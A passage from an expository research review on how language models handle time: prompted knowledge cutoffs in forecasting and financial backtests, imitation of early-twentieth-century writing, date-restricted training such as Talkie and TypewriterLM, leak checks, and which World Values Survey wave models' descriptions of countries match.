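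Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions, whose outcomes they could have learned. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the models' training data includes so much about elections and wars.

The models' written reasoning showed little sign of this. An automated check found no references to anything after the cutoff in over 98% of it. Reasoning models made such references slightly less often than the other models, but their remaining gap was larger (0.097 against 0.067).

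Part of the gap may arise because even a model that obeyed perfectly would have to forecast the newer questions from further away, at least two years compared with at most about 16 months for the older ones. Better evidence comes from questions settled in late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions settled after both cutoffs. If both had ignored everything after 2022, they should have scored about the same on the late-2024 questions too.

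This still doesn't show that DeepSeek had memorised the outcomes, because it may only have known more about the months leading up to them. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models did better on older questions than on newer ones even when all the questions were settled after the models' training cutoffs. The difference between memorising outcomes and knowing the background matters for measuring forecasting skill. But with a prompted cutoff of January 2023, the model should have ignored background from 2024 too.

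Even a slight influence from later knowledge can distort a forecasting score. If that knowledge moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from an honest estimate to the true outcome, the error shrinks to 1 − w times its original size, and the Brier score to (1 − w)² times its original value. For example, an honest forecast of 40% for an event that then happens has a Brier score of 0.36. Moving the forecast halfway to the outcome raises it to 70% and cuts this penalty by three quarters, to 0.09.

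The influence is easier to see with economic figures, because nobody can reliably predict an exact share price. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict past figures by choosing one of several values and saying whether they already knew the outcome. They then repeated the questions with the instruction "Assume that today is [date]. Answer as you would on that date," where the date was the last day of the previous month. The table shows the results without and with the date.

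| Model | Said it knew the outcome | Chose the right value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

Three of the four models almost never claimed to know the outcome once the prompt set a date, but the accuracy of all four barely changed. With the date set to 31 December 2020, GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "predicted" the correct price, $55.51. It had only four values to choose from, so one correct answer could be luck, but with these dated prompts it was right 83% of the time for the period its knowledge covers and 39% of the time for later dates. The instruction was shorter than the one in the Bitcoin and Olympics tests and didn't explicitly tell the model to disregard later knowledge, so a stricter one might work better.

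Checking a model's stated reasons can reveal later knowledge only if the model writes it down. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' explanations of their forecasts into single claims, checked when each claim could first have been known, and estimated how much each contributed to the forecast. With only a date in the prompt, later facts accounted for 5.2% of the stated basis for Qwen3.5-35B's forecasts, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5's and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4's. Having the models review their own claims cut these shares to 1.6%, 1.7% and 0.8%, but hardly changed their accuracy. Either the stated leaks had mattered little, or later knowledge was still affecting the forecasts without appearing in the explanations.

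In the same study, adding a search tool limited to earlier pages raised the share to 13.1% for Qwen and 4.7% for Claude, because websites give unreliable publication dates and edit pages after publishing them.

Simulated survey respondents provide similar evidence, though it concerns ignorance of a product rather than a period. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models to play people who had never heard of certain obscure items. In a separate check that put 96 questions to each of two models, the simulated people never claimed to know the item. The team compared ratings of real items with ratings of made-up ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". On a seven-point scale, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their made-up counterparts, while household chemicals with documented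 hazards scored 0.57 points lower than theirs. Real names sounding more convincing could explain the first difference but not the second. Likewise, a simulated voter from 1960 could give opinions that reflect a later event without ever mentioning it.

Because of these problems, some testers have stopped using prompted cutoffs. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of biomedical research ability, uses only papers first made public after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff that developers report for the models it tests. This approach still depends on the reported cutoffs being accurate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) got a model to describe a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that was announced only after the model's stated cutoff. They note that the model's release date is a safer limit.

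### Writing like someone from 1914

Historians need more than correct facts from a model, so Underwood and colleagues tested whether a modern one could write like the early twentieth century when given examples. They told GPT-4o the publication date of a book from 1905 to 1914, gave it one or twenty passages, and asked it to continue in the same style. Because people are poor at dating short passages, the researchers trained a small language model on American writing from 1810 to 2009 to estimate when a text was published.

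The estimated dates for the real passages clustered in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations clustered in the twenty-first. The team compared the two sets of dates with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and higher the more they differ. The divergence was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations from the period reduced it to 0.002, about as low as for a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

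Matching a period's style is a fairly easy test, so the team also used human judges. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, which was then part of Germany, and beri-beri, which writers often blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the questions and passages, and always tested it on questions it hadn't seen.

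Three experts first judged whether individual answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from ordinary GPT-4o mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. But they found the task very difficult and agreed only moderately, partly because they had to decide things like how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound. In a second test, new experts saw the genuine passage alongside one answer from each model and had to pick the genuine one. They chose it 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and ordinary GPT-4o mini's 4%. If the fine-tuned model's answers had been perfect imitations, the experts should have picked them about as often as the genuine passages.

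Depending on the model, up to 20% of the outputs contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by what was not yet known. Such an answer is consistent with the date in a sense, but no one writing in 1914 could have produced it.

Newer models do far better on style. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, each with a description of the writer or publication to imitate. A program again estimated each answer's date from its style. For the writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored answers by comparing them with genuine passages and flawed alternatives, on a scale where a genuine passage averages 90.

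| Model | Average error in style date | Writing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 years too late | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 years too late | 44.0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 3 years too late | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 years too early | 68.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 years too late | 71.4 |

The 2025 finding that prompting can't produce period style no longer holds for the best models. GPT-6 Astra also scored 96.1 on questions of knowledge and inference. Some of these are about things not yet invented by the specified date, and the model must say that it lacks the information. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 improved its style and writing but lowered its score on filling gaps in period texts from 65.6 to 38.9.

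The remaining faults are subtler. One question called for an 1861 US Army engineer's view on whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and received only 16% credit. The answer mentions no later event, but it probably lost credit for predicting the outcome too confidently.

Wording can also be anachronistic. An 1888 medical textbook calls the beat of the heart "the real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model calls it "the primary driver". Both phrases use words that existed in 1888, but the second was rare before 1960 and implies that there are other causes. Models also exaggerate what now seems strange about the past, giving characters too many *thees* and *thous* or making women excessively pious. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares such writing to costume drama, in which period style covers contemporary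 assumptions.

*TimeCapsule* concludes that a model can simulate the past authentically only if it cannot know the present. Underwood and colleagues are now less sure. In their tests, reasoning models shown a genuine answer next to a weak one of their own picked the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time. A model that can recognise its own anachronisms might learn to correct them, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

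## Does training only on text from before a date work better?

Training a model only on text from before a date is the most reliable way to keep later knowledge out of its answers. But these models are small and weak by the standards of 2026, and some later text still gets into their training data by accident. A less strict option is to train on text from all years and label each piece with its date.

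### Labelling text with its year

Ordinary pretraining mixes answers from different years without showing which are older. To fix this, Dhingra and colleagues at Google tried putting a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each piece of text. Ordinary training teaches a model P(y | x), the probability of some missing words y given the surrounding text x. With the label, the model learns P(y | t, x), where t is the year. A user can then select a year by putting a label in front of a question.

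The team started from T5, a Google model with about 770 million parameters, and trained it further on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. The model had to fill in blanked-out names and dates. The team trained one version without dates, one with each article's year as a label, and a third as nine separate models, each on a single year's news. The tests used news with blanks and unfinished statements such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", whose right answer changed between 2010 and 2020. These are the F1 scores.

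| Training | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year label | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The undated model often gave whichever name was most prominent in the whole period. For the head of the UK government in 2011, it gave Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the labelled model gave David Cameron. The label added only about 1.5 points for 2010 to 2018, even though the undated model got no year in its input. The label made no real difference to the smallest T5 and helped the largest, with 11 billion parameters, by about two points on changing facts.

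The labelled model scored better for 2019 and 2020 only because the label helped it keep giving answers that were still right. No version predicted a fact that changed after 2018, so the better scores don't mean that the labelled model could forecast.

Labelling the training text with dates was more useful for updating the model. After further training on a mixture of old news and news from 2019, the undated model learned the new facts but got worse on the old ones. The labelled model learned the new facts and forgot very little, as long as no more than about 60% of the mixture was new. With an even mixture, 10,000 further training steps did as well as retraining on everything for 300,000 steps. The labels probably help because a new fact labelled 2019 doesn't contradict an old one labelled 2015, so learning the new fact is less likely to overwrite the old one.

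The label is only a rough guide, because a news article may describe something that happened decades earlier. But only 3.9% of the sentences in the news collection mention a year from 2010 to 2018, so even a rough date adds information to nearly all of them.

However, a model given the label "year: 2012" still uses weights trained on news from 2018, so later events can influence its answers. To rule that out, developers have to exclude the later text from its training data.

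### Separate experts for separate periods

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, divided 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year slices. They trained a separate model, called an expert, from scratch on each slice. Each expert has 480 million parameters. When a query comes with a date, the system switches off every expert whose slice ends after that date and mixes the predictions of the rest:

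P(next word) = Σ w_k · P_k(next word), summed over the experts k that remain

Here P_k is the probability that expert k gives to a word, and the weights w_k add up to 1.

Suppose the query is about the British prime minister and is dated 2018. The system uses the experts for 2013–14, 2015–16 and 2017–18 and turns off the other three, so Boris Johnson's election in 2019 can't affect the answer. Say the three experts give "Theresa May" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and "David Cameron" 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. With equal weights, May gets 0.30 and Cameron 0.43, so the answer is wrong because the two older experts outweigh the newest. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, May gets 0.47 and Cameron 0.24. Faro and colleagues therefore also tried a small network that learns the weights from the text of the query, and a version that continues training the experts together with this network.

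Because each expert covers two years, the training cutoff can't match every query date. For a query from 2017, the 2017–18 expert's training data includes text from after the date, but without that expert the newest text is from 2016.

The team tested the system on 10,063 multiple-choice questions, partly drawn from Zhao and colleagues' TAQA. Wrong options include answers that were right in an earlier year and answers that became right only later. The two versions with learned weights scored about 3% higher than general models with around 3 billion parameters that were given the year in the prompt. The paper reports up to 15% fewer future-knowledge errors, in which a model picks an answer from a later year. Some of these errors remain because an expert can pick the later answer by chance even if its training text never included it.

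It is unclear, though, how much of the 15% gain comes from switching off the later experts. In the paper's conclusion, the figure covers temporally inconsistent answers in general, and according to its discussion of the results, the experts were especially good at avoiding past and irrelevant answers.

On eight general tests that don't involve dates, the best version averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text, a relative loss of 5.6%. The best version used all six experts in this comparison. The loss is probably larger for early dates, because a query from 2014 can use only one expert, which was trained on just 8.7 billion tokens.

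### A new model for every year

The simplest approach is to train a complete model for each cutoff. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text. One round of pretraining took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 GPUs.

The project is meant to keep later knowledge out of financial backtests. *DatedGPT*, Yan and Tang's conference poster on the project, gives an example of the problem from earlier research. A language model was asked to predict companies' risks for 2020 from their 2019 conference calls, and 6.8% of its outputs mentioned COVID-19, a term that didn't exist in 2019.

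Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them. If that date is correct, the collected text can't be newer, even if the page was edited later. But many pages are much older than the crawl that collected them, so separating text by date doesn't by itself prevent outdated answers. A model with a 2020 cutoff shouldn't contain information from 2021, but it may well give an answer that was right in 2016.

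Ordinary instruction data comes from present-day people and models, so the team built separate post-training data for each year. A 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turned documents from that year's training text into questions and answers. A script then rejected any pair containing a word that wasn't in the source document, except for listed connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This left about 60,000 pairs per year.

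To test the training cutoffs, the team measured each model's perplexity on news headlines about listed companies, quarter by quarter from 2013 to 2024. The 2020 model's perplexity fell until around its cutoff, then rose steadily. The other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. As a more direct test, the poster compares the probabilities that the twelve models assign to "Joe Biden" after a sentence that begins "The winner of the 2020 U.S. presidential election is President-elect".

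Training only on text from before a date doesn't teach a model to recognize questions about things that came later. When someone asked the 2024 model about Claude Code, which was released in February 2025, it made up an answer.

Yan and colleagues also used the yearly models to measure how much later knowledge helps in predicting returns. They had the models rate 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. With ratings from the model for the year before each headline, an increase of one standard deviation went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. The difference between the two sets of ratings also predicted returns by itself, which the team takes as evidence of later knowledge. Some of the 2024 model's advantage may come from being slightly better at reading headlines, since it averages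 41.8 on general tests, compared with 39.4 for the 2013 model. Yan and colleagues think differences in data quality are an unlikely cause, because they trained every model from scratch on the same amount of text.

Those averages are close to the scores of other open models of similar size, but that is a low standard. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the DatedGPT models score 23% to 24%, no better than guessing.

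Other families use the same idea. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) includes a model with a 1999 cutoff, which leaves more than two decades of later events to test it on, but its restricted training text makes it weaker than current models. *SciTBERT* (2026) covers scientific and technical writing with a model for each year from 2013 to 2025. Each model has its own tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Tokenizers give common words their own tokens, so one built on recent text could contain a word that nobody used at the cutoff.

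### Models of the more distant past

Developers who want a cutoff a century ago have to work from printed pages. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. Its 260 billion tokens come from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers chose the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States.

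Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, chose the last year before the First World War as their cutoff. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from digitised books in Harvard Library's collections. The rest includes parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

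Both groups tried to exclude all text from after their cutoff, and neither fully succeeded. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The full model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

### How later text gets in

Text from after the cutoff can get past a date filter because of how library catalogues date series. In the Harvard collection, a book's date is the year it was printed, but the date of a journal or other series may be the year the series began, so a filter that keeps everything dated before 1914 can also keep volumes printed much later. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the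 model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

A correctly dated work can also contain later additions. Modern editions of old books have new introductions and footnotes, and libraries add ownership stamps and catalogue numbers. Luo and colleagues used rules to remove stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic sequences of words, but the Roosevelt answers show that it missed some.

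Transcription is another risk. Conventional software for reading scanned pages makes so many errors that a model trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer systems based on AI models read the pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems insert modern facts into the text. The Talkie team is now building its own transcription system for historical documents.

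Post-training can reintroduce modern influences that filtering removed, because the model must learn to hold a conversation and texts from 1913 contain no examples of chatbot answers. Levine and colleagues first turned old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, into requests and replies. They then trained Talkie towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But after this training, the smaller Talkie model answered in lists, like a modern web article, and the team acknowledges that such feedback inevitably makes the behaviour anachronistic. The last step used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

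TypewriterLM's developers used a stricter rule. An answer can use only words from its source passage and a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou", with small allowances for word endings and scanning errors. Every number in the answer must also appear in the passage. For instance, if a passage describes a railway accident without naming its cause, the answer can't supply one with a word the passage lacks.

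They made two training sets this way. For the first, which has about 1,000 examples, Claude Opus wrote the questions and people checked them. For the second, which has 287,860 examples, a version of TypewriterLM wrote the questions. Modern models still helped select the examples in both sets, so some modern influence remains, though much less than in Talkie.

The rule may make the model less useful. On 376 requests that a historical model could plausibly answer, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of paired comparisons against GPT-1900, which has a 1900 cutoff and less than half as many parameters. GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern models had written freely. But the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show clearly how much the rule reduces usefulness.

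### Checking for leaks

Developers first check how surprising later events are to a model. The measure is bits per byte, which is closely related to perplexity:

BPB = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

A higher value means the model gave the description a lower probability. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise was higher for events after Talkie's cutoff, rising especially in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelling off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events up to its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones, while a modern Llama model's values stayed fairly flat from decade to decade.

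An average like this can't rule out leaks, because nearly all later events would still be surprising to a model whose training data included one stray volume on Czechoslovakia. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked each model about events and the years they happened. They used 1,744 events that a modern Gemini model could describe and date correctly. The same Gemini model graded the answers in two ways. The strict score requires the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed score requires only the information.

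| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger training set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The figures for later events are low partly because the models recall little about events from any period. TypewriterLM gives correct information about only a fifth of the events before its cutoff date. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, its 0.6% figure for later events would mean that the training text contained leaks about 3% of them. The true share could be higher, because the model probably recalls leaked events less often, since a leak may be a single document. It could also be lower, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. A more capable model trained on the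 same text would probably reveal more leaks.

The check covers only events. Luo and colleagues point out that later social values could also have leaked in and are much harder to detect.

### Two tests with different winners

A model with a clean boundary may still represent its period poorly. The Chronologic benchmark, which covers 1831 to 1930, offers two ways to test this. One is to grade the answers that a model writes. The other, which Underwood and colleagues call likelihood scoring, is to calculate the probability the model assigns to the genuine historical answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones, and count the most probable as its choice.

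The table gives the results as percentages, except for free writing, which is scored out of 100. "Gaps" means filling in missing parts of period texts, and "writing" means composing a passage or a line of dialogue to fit a given context.

| Model | Likelihood: gaps | Likelihood: writing | Likelihood: knowledge | Free: gaps | Free: writing | Free: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
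| Talkie, chat version | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |

Talkie leads on likelihood, but recent commercial models such as GPT-5.6 are far ahead of it in free writing. One reason is that the two tests measure different abilities. A likelihood score depends on how closely a model's probabilities match the way people wrote at the time. Modern models can do worse than random guessing on this test because the answers are long enough that style determines which one scores highest, and the models assign a higher probability to a modern-sounding wrong answer than to a genuine one. In free writing, a model has to produce only one suitable answer, and a reasoning model can work at length towards it, imitating a style that it would hardly ever produce by default.

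Free writing also depends on how well a model follows instructions. Talkie's chat version struggles even with instructions to fill in a blank, so its low scores partly reflect weak post-training rather than poor knowledge of the period.

Another reason is that the two tests compared Talkie with different models. Likelihood scoring needs access to a model's probabilities, which is difficult with closed models and reasoning models, so this test did not include GPT-5.6. Talkie's lead is over fairly weak open models. The best evidence that the period text itself helps is that a version of Talkie trained on modern web text chose the genuine answer for 18.2% of the gaps, compared with 39.5% for Talkie.

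Some of this benefit is possible without a strict boundary. Fine-tuning on period text raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on gaps from 8.6% to 36.2%, although the model retains what it learned about later times. On the writing questions it reached only 14.9%, well short of Talkie.

Talkie is also surprisingly poor at matching the style of a particular decade. The chat version's answers are on average 12.6 years too late in style, compared with 6.6 for GPT-5.6. Talkie's training text covers the whole century but probably contains more from the later decades, and excluding everything after 1930 doesn't teach a model how writing from 1850 differs from writing from 1920. Labelling the text by year, as Dhingra and colleagues did, might help.

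Underwood and colleagues don't find any of the models fully persuasive. The best free-writing score is 71.7 on a scale where genuine passages average 90, and readers can still recognise the results as pastiche. No model yet does well enough on likelihood for the research they have in mind, such as measuring how acceptable a piece of advice from a 1910 etiquette book was in different decades, countries and kinds of writing.

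### What the boundary costs

Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with its modern, web-trained version, which has the same design and used the same amount of computation, to separate the effect of old text from that of model size. Talkie did worse on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic. The team suspects that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

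The language of the tests also affects scores. Luo and colleagues rewrote 2,048 everyday questions in the prose of around 1800, turning "baking cookies" into baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters, fell from 66% to 54% but was still well ahead.

More text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would be much better than Talkie but still far behind the models people use now.

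For backtesting, training only on text from before the date is worth the loss in capability. Prompting a model to observe a cutoff leaves its knowledge of later share prices almost intact, so a good score from a stronger model may be poor evidence that it can forecast. A teacher who wants students to question a simulated Victorian engineer would currently do better with a commercial model and a detailed prompt, but would have to watch for caricature.

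Neither approach can recover what people never published. Talkie's text is almost all English because its developers wanted to check sources in a language they knew well. TypewriterLM's is mainly American and British. Even in those countries, book writers were mostly from the elite. Underwood and colleagues deliberately included women, a formerly enslaved man and books printed in Bombay and Tokyo in their benchmark, but they accept that published writing still favours elite experience. Testing whether a model represents people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would require a different benchmark, which they expect to be very difficult to build.

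## Which period's national values does a model report, and does naming a year change them?

When a prompt asks about a country's values without naming a year, current models give answers close to the country's latest survey. For many countries, though, the answers fit an earlier survey better, and naming the year of the latest one barely changes them. The evidence that models' knowledge of values is several years out of date, like much of their factual knowledge, is weaker than the published figures suggest. The usual measure of this lag would find one even in a model whose only errors were random.

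### A dated record of values

Since 1981, the World Values Survey (WVS) has asked people in over 120 countries and regions about subjects such as religion, family, politics and trust. Its researchers repeat the survey about every five years and have published seven waves. The latest covers 66 countries and regions, usually with at least 1,000 respondents in each. Many questions stay the same between waves, so researchers can compare a model's description of a country with answers from different years to see which it fits best.

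The Inglehart–Welzel map uses a country's answers to ten of these questions to place it on two axes. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country is more traditional if its people say God is important in their lives, take great pride in their nationality, want more respect for authority, and think children should learn religious faith and obedience. It is more secular if they think children should learn independence and determination instead, and if they find abortion easier to justify. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. A country is nearer the self-expression end if its people trust others, call themselves happy, sign petitions, accept homosexuality, and put free speech and a say in government ahead of order and stable prices.

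Daryani and colleagues calculate a country's position on each axis as an average over its items:

position = average of s × (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the country's average answer to an item, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation across all respondents in the survey data, and s is +1 or −1, chosen so that a higher score always means more secular or more self-expressive. For example, one item asks how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 for never to 10 for always. Respondents average 3.58, with a standard deviation of 3.21, so a country that averages 5.2 gets (5.2 − 3.58) / 3.21, or about 0.5, for that item. Most countries' final positions lie within 0.7 of zero on each axis, and countries are on average 0.40 from the centre of the map.

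### Describing values and holding them

In studies of this kind, researchers ask a model to predict how a population would answer, not to give its own view. The instruction in Daryani and colleagues' study is "Estimate the distribution of answers across that population." For the item on homosexuality, the model has to give a probability for each point on the ten-point scale. A model can correctly predict that a population mostly condemns homosexuality and still not condemn it when a user asks for advice.

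These studies therefore measure only one kind of value default, the positions a model attributes to a society. If a model's description of Japan fits a survey from 2010, this doesn't show that the model's own moral advice reflects the values of 2010.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, ask which countries and periods models' opinions resemble. Their standard prompt names no country and tells the model to answer from its understanding of "how humans may respond", so they compare each country with the model's description of people in general rather than with the model's own opinions.

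### The latest of three waves

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, from Aya 23 to GPT-5, on 75 questions that appear in waves 5, 6 and 7, which run from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. They scored how closely each model's predicted answers matched each country's real answers, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The models' answers agreed best with the latest wave and varied less from country to country in that wave than in earlier ones.

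However, this result covers only a few countries. For each model, Liu and colleagues kept only the countries whose answers the model matched about as well as the all-country average did, with the two scores differing by less than 0.02. Five of the eight models had enough such countries, between five and eight each. For GPT-5, they were Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. Most of the 66 countries in the latest wave, including nearly all of the poorer ones, were left out.

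The choice of countries may also have biased the result toward wave 7. Liu and colleagues used wave 7 to select the countries a model matched well, then found that the model matched those countries best in wave 7. Models matched most countries worse than the average human answer did, so the filter mainly selected countries with unusually good wave 7 scores. Some of those scores will have been good partly by luck, which wouldn't carry over to waves 5 and 6.

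Liu and colleagues suggest, but do not test, two reasons why recent opinion might fit best. The people who rate models' answers during post-training hold contemporary views, and mobile internet and social media have produced more text than survives from earlier years. Their prompt includes neither a country nor a year, so the comparison does not show whether a model describes a particular country as it was in a particular year.

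### Forty countries on the map

Daryani and colleagues put the country and the year into the prompt. They used waves 4 to 7, which cover roughly 1999 to 2023, and kept every country that took part in wave 7 and at least two of the other three waves. This gave 40 countries, 14 with four surveys and 26 with three, for a total of 134 country-waves (surveys of one country in one wave).

The researchers asked four models the ten questions in three ways. The first prompt described only "a population of adults". The second named the country, as in "Consider adults living in Argentina." The third added the year of a survey, as in "Consider adults living in Argentina in 2017." Each model answered each question ten times. The researchers then averaged the probabilities and placed the result on the map with the same formula they used for the surveys.

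The table gives the average distance between a model's answer and the country's latest surveyed position.

| Model | No country or year | Country named | Country and latest survey year named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.532 | 0.153 | 0.151 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.550 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.616 | 0.238 | 0.231 |

Naming the country cut the error by roughly two thirds. The remaining error is well below 0.40, the average country's distance from the centre of the map, so the models clearly distinguish between countries. The models' description of a "population of adults" was not a world average. Of the 40 countries, those described most similarly to it included Uruguay, Argentina and the United States.

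Averaged over the four models, the errors ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. The models did worst on Thailand, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Egypt. A shortage of text can't easily explain these results, since the web has plenty of Japanese and Korean text.

### Finding an implicit anchor

Daryani and colleagues dated these descriptions by taking each model's answer when the prompt named only the country and finding the survey wave whose position was closest to it. They call that wave the model's implicit anchor for the country.

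Take an imaginary country with three surveys, and a model that places it at 0.08 on the first axis and −0.08 on the second.

| Survey year | Traditional to secular | Survival to self-expression | Distance from the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| 2012 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2018 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The last distance, for example, is the square root of 0.02² + 0.08². The 2012 survey is closest, so the implicit anchor is 2012 and the lag is six years.

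This analysis covered the 36 countries that had moved noticeably on the map. It excluded Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, whose surveys are too close together to tell apart.

| Model | Average lag | Median lag | Countries whose latest survey was closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 0 years | 20 of 36 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 0 years | 21 of 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 5.5 years | 15 of 36 |
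| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 13 of 36 |

Gemini's average lag of 4.5 years behind each country's latest survey combines 20 countries with no lag and 16 where the lag averages about ten years. The other models' lags also average ten or eleven years in the countries where they have one. The models therefore differ in how often an older survey fits better than the latest one, but hardly at all in how much older that survey is.

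### Why the average favours the latest survey

Daryani and colleagues also averaged the distances over all 36 countries, and every model's answers were closest on average to the latest survey. Gemini's average distance was 0.155 from the latest survey, 0.186 from the one before and 0.226 from the one before that. Claude's averages were 0.180, 0.184 and 0.227, but its answers were closest to the latest survey for only 13 of the 36 countries.

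Both results can be true because an average depends on the size of each difference, while a count of countries doesn't. Suppose that a model's answer for one country is 0.10 from the latest survey and 0.30 from the previous one, and that its answers for two other countries are each 0.20 from the latest and 0.18 from the previous one. The average distance is then 0.17 for the latest surveys and 0.22 for the previous ones, so the latest fit better on average, even though the previous survey is closer in two of the three countries.

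The two small differences in this example can't support a claim about which year the model describes, but each would add a full gap between surveys to the average lag. Claude's averages for the latest survey and the one before are almost equal, which suggests that small differences decided many of its anchors.

### Does the lag measure age?

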